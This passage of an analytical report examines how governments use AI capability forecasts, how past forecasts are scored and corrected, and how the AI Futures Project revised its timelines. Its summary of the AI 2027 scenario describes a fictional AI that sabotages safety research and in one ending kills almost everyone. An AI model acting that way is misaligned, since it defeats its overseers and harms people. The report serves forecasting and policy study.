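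Automated research can also cause other dangers to be demonstrated too late to prepare for them. Suppose AI able to design new pathogens is two years away at the current pace, and the safeguards take 18 months to build. If automated research doubles the pace, the danger is one year away. Safeguards would then be six months late if begun today, and 18 months late if begun after a demonstration. The ministry therefore has to act on a forecast, even in a security matter.

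Sarma and colleagues concede that the categories overlap, but they don't say which rule should take priority. In this case the ministry could keep funding the centre and put strict conditions only on experiments in which AI agents improve other AI systems. If it can't separate the two, I expect most officials to put security first when the harm would be irreversible, because a delayed research programme can resume later.

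### Official planning in Brussels and Washington

Senior politicians also refer to AI forecasts in their speeches. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* quotes European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen at the EU's annual budget conference in 2025. She said that when negotiators agreed the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but that she now expected this to happen in 2026.

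The EU's current budget runs from 2021 to 2027, so on this account the expected date moved by more than twenty years within one budget period. That is a good argument for letting officials revise budgets midway, but weak evidence that the forecast shaped this one. The remark doesn't define "human reasoning" or identify any spending that an earlier date would have changed.

RAND Europe thinks it is too early to know whose AGI timelines are right, but it considers Europe underprepared if AGI comes soon. It fears that European countries will have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and relative economic decline. It wants European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to commission an AGI Preparedness Report with the authority of Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. The new report would cover how Europe can benefit from AGI while staying sovereign, how its institutions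 and societies can prepare, and how it can help keep the world stable. Officials could answer much of this without agreeing on when AGI will arrive, but they would need estimated dates to work out which preparations can finish in time.

The United States has put forecasting into law, at least for its military. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the relevant part of the defence authorisation act for 2026. The act told the Secretary of Defense to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. Its members must meet at least every three months and have to:

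- analyse the forecast path of technologies that could lead to AGI, over several time horizons
- assess how adversaries might develop and use AI
- write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist
- plan how people can override such systems, and estimate the money, staff and infrastructure required.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and the Pentagon's heads of finance and purchasing are members. The people who receive the forecasts can therefore change budgets, which is rare for a forecasting exercise. But the act doesn't require probabilities or any later check on accuracy. The committee must submit a report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. Its mandate ends eleven months later, so it may never have to explain a forecast that was wrong.

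In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that at its first meeting the group decided to commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers and to arrange "early warnings" from AI laboratories about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The government would learn quickly about problems that had already occurred, but a planner with a two-year project needs information about abilities that AI doesn't have yet.

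### Preparing to pace AI research

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) assess this request in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They find good evidence of rapid progress towards automation, but much less evidence about how far automation would speed up AI progress or how dangerous that would be. They aren't sure that pacing would do more good than harm. They still favour preparing, partly because the direct risks are serious and partly because a public backlash could otherwise produce crude measures such as broad bans on data centres.

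Their solution is to look for low-regret measures, which should meet five criteria:

- They target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
- They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely.
- They don't put careful laboratories and countries at a systematic disadvantage.
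- They don't create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

The third criterion describes a robust action. The others guard against harm from the policy itself, which a forecast of AI capability doesn't cover.

Reporting requirements do well on this test. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department regular confidential assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If AI research turns out to be hard to automate, these requirements will have created little more than some extra paperwork.

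The power to limit how fast AI improves is harder to judge. A December 2026 article in Transformer describes a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would give the government this power. An unused power does little harm, but a future government could misuse it, and using it needlessly would be very expensive. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, which is probably too late if Lifland and colleagues' forecast for automated AI research is right.

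Fist and colleagues would rather set thresholds for dangerous levels of automation. Once a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading existing AI faster. Spreading AI faster may not always be low-regret, though, because rapid adoption causes the widespread job losses in Transformation Economy. There, the incentives could make research safer but also bring the layoffs forward, so a government that adopted this plan would have more reason to prepare income support early.

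### Why officials leave forecasts unused

Forecasts seldom show officials how their own decisions would change the odds, so they don't help the employment department choose between longer courses and income support. Sarma and colleagues add that planning based on forecasts rarely develops by itself and probably needs direction from senior officials. The US defence committee has that direction. The British office encourages departments to use its scenarios and offers to help them, but a busy department can ignore encouragement more easily than direction.

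In *Powerless Predictions*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that some groups make sophisticated forecasts of AI and others campaign for laws, but almost nobody works out what the forecasts imply for political strategy. Writing in 2025, a month after *AI 2027* came out, he listed several failures by AI safety advocates in 2023 and 2024. They didn't foresee that AI's growing economic value would turn governments away from safety. Their close ties to one side of politics left President Biden's executive order on AI exposed to repeal. They also supported laws based on compute thresholds, which became less precise as the technology changed, and he thinks this contributed to the veto of California's SB 1047.

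Only the compute example depends much on forecasting the technology. The others are mostly failures to predict politics, and a perfect AI timeline wouldn't have prevented them. Leicht is also judging with hindsight, and he is criticizing advocacy groups, not civil servants. His diagnosis could still be right, since somebody has to turn "AI may automate office work by 2029" into a draft law and a list of likely allies. But whoever does that needs political forecasts as well as technical ones.

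He argues for doing this work in advance because chances to pass AI laws come suddenly, after a major misuse or a wave of layoffs, and don't last long. The events of 2026 fit this fairly well. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes how a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act appeared after the Mythos announcement in April, and how its sponsors turned its core into the FRONTIER Act within seven weeks. Anyone who began drafting after the announcement would have had little time to influence the text.

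Leicht wants each policy organisation to bet on one narrow prediction. A group that expects job losses would build alliances with trade unions now, so that people trust it when the losses come. If events go another way, the group may become nearly useless, and he accepts this because other groups will have made other bets. That could work for charities, provided their funders don't all favour the same prediction. A government department must stay useful across a range of futures, but it could give a small team the job of preparing for one scenario in detail while the rest of the department works on plans that would work in several.

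Forecasts also go out of date faster than official documents. The British office cites METR's estimate that the time horizon of leading AI models rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. The office's first scenarios dated from 2023 but weren't public until April 2025, in the middle of that rise. A department that tested a policy against those scenarios in 2025 would have good reason to test it again.

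Some disputes would remain even if every forecast were up to date and accurate. Bullock considers the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for AI safety anyone has proposed, but thinks the draft would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. Congress would still have to make a political choice about how much power to leave with the states.

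## How past forecasts are scored and corrected

A planner can judge how far to trust a forecast only if someone has compared earlier forecasts with what happened. The comparison shows how large the errors were and, more important for anyone with a deadline, whether forecasters usually expected AI advances too early or too late.

### Scoring three questions

A usable forecasting question specifies the event, the deadline and the source that will settle it, unlike "Will AI be good at programming next year?", which cannot be scored. It also specifies what happens if that source disappears. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey question on whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, so the question was never resolved.

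Suppose two forecasters, Rosa and Ken, record their probabilities for three invented questions on 1 January and then wait until 31 December.

| Question | Rosa | Ken | Outcome | Rosa's squared error | Ken's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI system score 80% or more on a named coding test, according to its public leaderboard? | 70% | 30% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Will over 20% of firms report using AI in the statistics office's December survey? | 40% | 10% | No | 0.16 | 0.01 |
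| Will a driverless taxi service open to the public in Rome? | 10% | 5% | No | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

The Brier score is the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Rosa scores 0.087 and Ken 0.168. Ken was closer on two of the three questions but did worse overall because squaring gives large errors more weight.

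The score also rewards honesty. If Rosa believes the chance is 70% and reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90%, it worsens to 0.25. Some organisers now publish the score as a percentage, called the Brier Index. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains the index, which puts coin-flip guessing at 50% and perfect foresight at 100%, and leaves the rankings unchanged.

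To check calibration, the scorer groups forecasts by their stated probability and counts how many of the events happened. If Rosa is perfectly calibrated, about 14 of 20 events she put at 70% should happen, but the count could easily be anywhere from 10 to 18. The scorer can therefore detect only gross errors from 20 forecasts and can learn almost nothing from three. With three, the most anyone can do is add up the probabilities and compare the total with the number of events that happened. Rosa expected 1.2 events, Ken expected 0.45, and one happened.

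Forecasts about AI are harder to score because their outcomes tend to move together. One breakthrough can settle a dozen benchmark questions in the same month, and a forecaster who didn't predict it will look wrong on all of them because of a single mistake.

### Early predictions and surveys of researchers

In a 2012 review, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some of them decades old. The experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of laypeople, and many people in both groups predicted that it would arrive 15 to 25 years after they were writing. Most of the predictions could not be scored because their dates had not yet passed. The review is therefore better evidence that experts had no special method than that they were inaccurate.

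The large surveys of AI researchers have the same problem, but they repeat their questions, so anyone can see how the answers change. In 2016 the combined forecast gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. The date was almost the same in the 2022 round, about 2060, but Grace and colleagues reported 2047 for the 2023 round, 13 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues note that the date for full automation of all occupations moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In the December 2024 round, the date for all tasks moved another five years earlier, to 2042.

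The revision suggests a bias, although the forecast can't be scored until the event happens. If the 2016 forecast had been right, the estimated time remaining would have shrunk by eight years by the end of 2024. It shrank by 27, from 45 years to 18. Forecasters who use evidence well should revise in both directions, because their forecasts already account for any trend they can foresee. A single large revision could be bad luck, but the later ones make that explanation less likely.

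Some of the movement could come from who answered. About 10% of the researchers invited to the latest round replied, according to Portfolio, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey uses to find researchers. The way answers are combined also matters. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that taking the median of respondents' curves instead of averaging them has a large effect on the result, but reports very low confidence that this would be an improvement.

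### The 2022 tournament

Better evidence comes from the 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters debated threats to humanity and answered short-range questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores 169 people's forecasts on the first 38 of the 172 questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI achieved.

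| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts were both badly wrong in the same direction on the Olympiad question. On that question alone, the superforecasters' squared error was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible.

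Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual didn't beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the trend rule. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

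The forecasters' pessimism did not extend to green technology, which they expected to advance faster than it did. Superforecasters thought machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts thought 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Expecting every technology to arrive sooner because of the AI results would have made these errors worse.

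### Capabilities in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel now makes new forecasts every month. In one round, *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public responded. The experts included computer scientists, economists and think-tank staff.

Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute have mostly underestimated how much AI would improve and how soon. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. The best score at the end of 2025 was 53%, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

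In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The median forecast implies that task length would double about every seven months, the average rate from 2019 to 2025. The four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo was already using would have given 6.4 hours. The experts may have extended the older, slower trend.

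At the start of 2025, a different group of 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter, forecast several benchmark scores for the end of that year and did much better.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
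| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |

Half of these respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Those who expected such machines after 2030 made slightly better forecasts, though the difference could be chance, so the survey doesn't support the conclusion that people who expect AI early forecast better. The Cybench forecast was wrong because many respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores.

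Mathematics produced the largest errors. In December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, less than two years after the forecast, though formally validating the result could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

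The expert panel looked more optimistic. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives the median expert's chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or help substantially, by 2040 as 60%. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is 4% a year, so even these experts would have been surprised by a solution in 2026. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. He thought there might be a wide gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and real discovery. In this case, forecasters who discounted benchmark scores because of the common warning that they exaggerate what AI can do in practice ended up further from the truth.

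Some forecasters have instead predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, a figure later revised to about 75%. Todd found that company leaders were also slightly too optimistic.

### Adoption and economic effects

Revenue forecasts have also been too low. The 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old, when the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling from the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion. The old figure therefore explains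 only about a fifth of the shortfall, most of which came from revenue growing almost fivefold.

The next year's forecasts were too low again. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. AI also assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, compared with a typical forecast of 4%.

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, although that is an easy forecast over one or two years. The 421 forecasters overestimated public concern. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

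A planner shouldn't apply the same correction to every forecast. A developer ordering computing capacity has had good reason to raise recent revenue forecasts. An employment ministry has no comparable evidence that forecasters expect job losses too late, because hardly any forecasts of large losses have reached their target dates.

Forecasters in the same survey also estimated whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of three other risks during 2025. The median forecast was 60% for hacking, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The outcomes depended on the company's decisions as well as the abilities of its models.

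### Forecasting something that has already happened

In a study of biological risk from language models, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, experts made a different kind of error. They predicted that AI would later gain a capability that tests suggested it already had. According to Epoch AI, both biology experts and superforecasters drastically underestimated how much help AI could give. A test can't establish that a real person would succeed in making a weapon, but the experts were also wrong about the test result, which somebody could have checked on the day they answered.

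In an invented example, a ministry asks experts in January 2026 when AI will be able to guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work. They say January 2031. The ministry needs 18 months to set up screening of orders for synthetic DNA, so it plans to start in July 2029. If AI already has the ability, the country goes without screening for five years. Had the ministry tested current models first and started at once, the country would have gone without screening for 18 months.

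The remedy for this plan is to measure what today's systems can do before asking anyone about the future, and to show forecasters the results. The revenue survey shows how easily an old starting figure influences the answers. A trigger would not fix the plan if the ministry starts testing only near the expected date, nor would a wider range of dates that begins in 2028.

### Correcting the next forecast

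The best evidence that forecasts can improve comes from a contest that IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2013, with more than 200 questions on world affairs. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, describe how their team won. Training people to avoid common biases improved accuracy by about 10%. Working in teams or prediction markets added about another 10%, and recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for a similar share of the team's lead over its rivals. The largest gain, about 35% over a plain average, came from a statistical adjustment called extremizing.

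Extremizing pushes the group's average away from 50%. One simple version replaces a probability p with

pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where a is larger than 1. With a = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes about 84%. The reasoning is that each forecaster knows part of the story and hedges for the rest, so the group as a whole has more evidence than its average suggests. That fails when everyone makes the same mistake. Applied to the Olympiad question, the formula would have cut the superforecasters' 2.3% to less than 0.1%. Recent AI forecasts seem to contain a lot of shared error, so a method that did well on elections and oil prices could do harm here.

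When past forecasts share the same error, the next forecast should be shifted to correct for it instead. If they assumed half the growth that occurred, for example, the forecaster can double the growth rate in the next one. This works only while the cause of the error lasts, and forecasters who know their record may already have adjusted. Todd used to place his estimates halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He corrected this by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. His revenue forecast for 2026 may now be too high, so doubling it because of his earlier record would be a mistake.

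Giving more weight to people with good records also helps, at least over short periods. Tetlock and colleagues put the top 2% of their forecasters into separate teams each year, and these superforecasters kept their lead. But the record has to be on the subject being forecast. A planner who chose advisers by their scores on world politics would have picked the superforecasters, who in 2022 gave the four AI results an average chance of 9.7%, while domain experts gave 24.6%. Todd suggests reading "in six months" from company leaders as "in six to 18 months". This rule would have done well recently, but he found it in hindsight, after a period of fast progress, and the leaders are selling the product.

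If outcomes miss the range on both sides, the forecaster should widen it. For example, if only half of the outcomes land inside ranges that should contain 80% of them, and the errors follow a bell curve, the ranges need to be about 1.9 times as wide. If nearly all the misses are outcomes that came before the range, it would be better to move the range earlier, because widening it in both directions mostly adds late dates without support from past outcomes. Wider ranges are also less useful to the planner, since a forecast that covers every year from 2027 to 2060 may no longer help in choosing between actions.

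Sometimes the benchmark used to score a forecast can no longer measure progress well. Scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues, and some benchmark questions leak into training data. By September 2026 the best score on FrontierMath was 94%, so even a much better model could gain only six more points. Sarma and colleagues suggest using tests that add new questions every month and question sets that developers never see.

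When a new test replaces an old one, the scores no longer form a continuous record. A forecaster who wants to continue the old trend has to run some older models on the new test, so that the two scales overlap. Correcting an existing test can also interfere with scoring. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that in June 2026 the organisation corrected 123 problems in the three easier tiers and removed five, while people had open forecasts on the results. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), which began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of the evidence, argues that a forecast date means little unless the observations behind it are comparable and the stated uncertainty allows for changes in the test.

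### Whether short-range accuracy carries over to years

All these corrections rely on forecasts that resolved quickly. The dates planners most want to know are years away, and skill at forecasting months ahead may not extend that far. The Forecasting Research Institute compared people's short-range accuracy in the 2022 tournament with their estimates of long-term risks and found that the correlations were all close to zero. Optimists and pessimists about the century had done about equally well on the questions that could be checked, so their scores were no reason to prefer either side's long-term estimates.

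Forecasting skill lasts for some months. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead separated events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead, according to a 2015 study cited by Hindustan Times. In an earlier study of 284 experts and about 29,000 predictions, Tetlock found that the experts were generally overconfident. Those who disliked open questions were especially likely to exaggerate how much they knew about the distant future of their own field.

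Long-range forecasts take years to score, so the first results come mostly from short-range ones. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 111 questions commissioned in 2019, with ranges from six months to more than six years. Only 69 had clear answers by June 2023. AI forecasters also have few scored long-range forecasts. They match the best humans on ForecastBench, a running test of forecasting skill, but the questions settled so far are mostly the shortest-range ones. Good Judgment, which makes this point, sells forecasts by humans, but the point holds anyway. Developers can also test an AI forecaster on past events by showing it only data from before those events. To test an eight-year forecast fairly, they would need a model that had learned nothing from those eight years.

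One way to find faults in a long-range forecast before its date is to look for contradictions. On 26 June 2026, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* showed an 80% chance of AGI before 2039 and a 78% chance before 2040. AGI that arrives before 2039 also arrives before 2040, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. The difference is small, but it is a reason not to read anything into a gap of two percentage points.

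Another way to score a forecast is to check its inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that the main assumptions of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 compute model held up well, but that its date, in the 2050s, was about twenty years too late. An error in a growth rate can cause a miss of this size. To use invented figures, if AI needs ten million times more effective compute, reaching that level takes 27 years at 1.8-fold growth a year and ten years at fivefold growth. Forecasters could compare such a rate with real data after two or three years. In 2025 John Crox made this comparison for a later version of the model, using measurements from 2020 to 2025.

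A panel can also forecast its own future opinion, and organisers can score that forecast sooner than one about a distant event. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel tried something like this with a question about rapid AI progress, but the blogger titotal argues in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that many respondents probably misread it. They may have given the probability of rapid progress instead of predicting what the panel would later judge. The institute that runs the panel corrected the wording in its report but maintained that its main findings stood. titotal suggests also asking for the probability of rapid progress itself, which adds one question but lets organisers separate respondents' beliefs about AI from their beliefs about the panel.

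These checks can rule out a forecast that contradicts itself or relies on a growth rate that has already proved wrong, and short-range scores can rule out a method that keeps missing in one direction, but none of them can confirm a date. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament closes in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and domain experts a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. A government that starts a three-year project now will finish it before anyone can score the answers.

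## How use in planning changes a forecasting model

Forecasters keep revising long-range dates before anyone can check whether they were right. The AI Futures Project has published its reasons for each revision since it released *AI 2027* in April 2025, so outsiders can see how many came from new data and how many came from trying to plan with the forecast. New data explains most of the changes to its dates in 2026. The largest single revision came from mistakes the team found in its own model. Planning has had a smaller effect, mainly on which questions the team can answer with the model.

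### The *AI 2027* scenario

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain comes close to automating its coding in early 2027, and China steals its model. AI then does more and more of the research that improves AI. Within about a year this produces superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best people at every cognitive task. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research. In one ending, the company keeps racing China, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everybody. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works.

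In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland described how the team chose the scenario's dates. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when they began writing in 2024, but it had moved somewhat later by publication. Lifland's median was around 2031. They left the scenario in 2027, which they all still considered one of the most likely years, partly because moving it to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. Building a scenario around the forecast made it harder to revise. Planners who build a detailed scenario could avoid some of this rewriting by dating events in months after a milestone instead of calendar years.

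While writing the scenario, the team also found a problem that hadn't come up in any forecast. They tried to write a happy ending for a world in which making AI safe takes much longer than a few months, but they couldn't find believable geopolitical assumptions that would give anyone that much time. They learned this about politics from using the forecasts, without any prediction having failed, and it didn't change their dates.

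The forecast behind the scenario extended METR's time-horizon trend to the level that its authors thought a "superhuman coder" would need. A superhuman coder is a slightly more demanding target than the Automated Coder. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

### Mistakes in the first model

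In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model, which moved its median for full coding automation three to five years later. *AI Futures Model* (2025) breaks down the five-year shift, which is based on Lifland's estimates. With his estimates, the old model gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder and the new one gave December 2031.

| Change to the model | Moves the date later by about |
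|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| The leading company's compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research progress depends on compute for experiments as well as on labour | 1 year |
| New estimates of other quantities, mostly to do with time horizons | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 of the five years came from time horizons growing more slowly than the old model had predicted. Much of the rest came from rethinking how research works. For instance, nobody had noticed that the old model assumed software improvements don't get harder to find, so that if AI doubled the speed of research, progress would run twice as fast forever. In practice each improvement tends to take more work than the last, so the benefit of a one-time speedup fades. The team also found a bug in how the old model estimated the speedup from AI systems more capable than those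 of the day but less capable than a superhuman coder.

Lifland had already allowed for such mistakes. The old model's median for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but his personal median was 2030 because he suspected that unknown errors made the model's date too early. He made a similar adjustment to the new model's median for the Automated Coder, moving it from late 2030 to mid-2032. Kokotajlo intuitively favoured an earlier date than his version's median of late 2029, but he kept that median and widened the range on both sides.

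Kokotajlo also wrote down what would change his mind. He would move his forecast earlier if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if it only doubled. He wanted better data on coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. He thought benchmark progress would probably slow within a year or two, and said he would move his forecast earlier if it didn't. Naming this evidence in advance helps planners judge the next revision, because it makes a surprise harder to explain away.

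### The revisions of 2026

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Halstead's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Somewhat after 2027 (AGI) | 2030 (superhuman coder) | – |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The dates from December 2025 onwards are for the Automated Coder.

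Benchmark progress hadn't slowed by April. Kokotajlo and colleagues added results for three new models, switched to an updated version of METR's measurements and shortened their estimates of the doubling time. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady doubling time of four months, that change alone would remove 1.6 doublings and bring the forecast date forward by about six months. The team also gave some weight to sales of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, which had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

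In August, Kokotajlo mostly followed the model. Lifland again set his date later than the model's, to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Halstead, who was publishing his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was overconfident. He lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. He worried, among other things, that AI might become much better at writing code without becoming equally trustworthy, so that people would still have to check its work.

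Lifland's personal median shifted later by about two and a half years and then back. A planner who postponed a three-year project in December because there seemed to be more time would have regretted it by summer.

A reader of the August update pointed out that Lifland's and Kokotajlo's dates have not converged. In December, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was about 1.7 times as far away as Kokotajlo's. In August it was 2.7 times as far away, although the gap in years had narrowed slightly. Lifland replied in the comments that the ratio can be misleading, since medians one day and ten days away would call for much the same actions. But he agreed that the situation was somewhat concerning, and another member of the team said they felt "angst" about it.

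Whether the gap matters depends on the plan. A two-year project that began in August 2026 would probably finish too late on Kokotajlo's forecast but in time on Lifland's. The disagreement matters much less for a six-month project. Another reader preferred that the forecasters keep their separate views unless one built up a clearly better record. That seems right for planners too, because a single agreed date would hide how much the forecasts depend on judgement.

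### Why the team stopped relying on time horizons

In December, Kokotajlo wondered whether full coding automation would require a time horizon of one month at 80% reliability or one of 100 years. Those two answers are more than ten doublings apart, which is almost three and a half years at a steady four-month doubling time.

The shape of the trend causes as much trouble. Lifland expects time horizons to grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. He also has an intuition that moving from a 100-year task to a 500-year one takes fewer new skills than moving from a one-minute task to a five-minute one.

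A small change in how quickly doubling times shrink can greatly change the forecast. Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes four months, and each later one takes 95% as long as the one before. The time horizon then becomes infinite after 4 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or 80 months. If each doubling takes 90% as long instead, it becomes infinite after 40 months. Yet the first five doublings take about 18 months at 95% and 16 at 90%, so data from that period might not show which path AI is on. Lifland set this percentage partly from his own judgment of how hard the various jumps would be.

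AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, who worked at METR at the time but not on time horizons, pointed out that METR's task times come from people who succeed. If one person in 10,000 can do a type of task in an hour, and an AI succeeds at 30% of such tasks, the AI's 50% time horizon is less than an hour, even though it does far better than most people would. Lifland agreed that this was unintuitive. He prefers a definition that assumes the person always finishes eventually. METR's existing tasks were also becoming too easy to give good measurements of the newest models.

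Kokotajlo said in December that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extend if the data existed. In April, a comment under the update by Kokotajlo and colleagues named uplift studies as the most notable alternative. The team added uplift and company revenue to the model in August. Kokotajlo therefore wanted a better measure before the team published its policy scenario in July 2026, and the stated reasons for the switch are about forecasting, not planning.

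### The uplift calculation

An uplift of 1 means that AI gives engineers no help, so the model follows the gain above 1. If that gain doubles every d months, then:

months until the Automated Coder = d × log₂[(target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a target uplift of 20, and a doubling time of 5 months for the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, that is about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

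| Present uplift | Doubling time | Target uplift | Months | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The last row uses the target implied by the team's full model. Raising the target from 20 to 32 delays the result by less than four months, whereas the time horizons that Kokotajlo considered possible were years apart. The method's main advantage is that uncertainty about the target has less effect on the result. The present uplift now matters more than the target, and the evidence about the uplift is poor.

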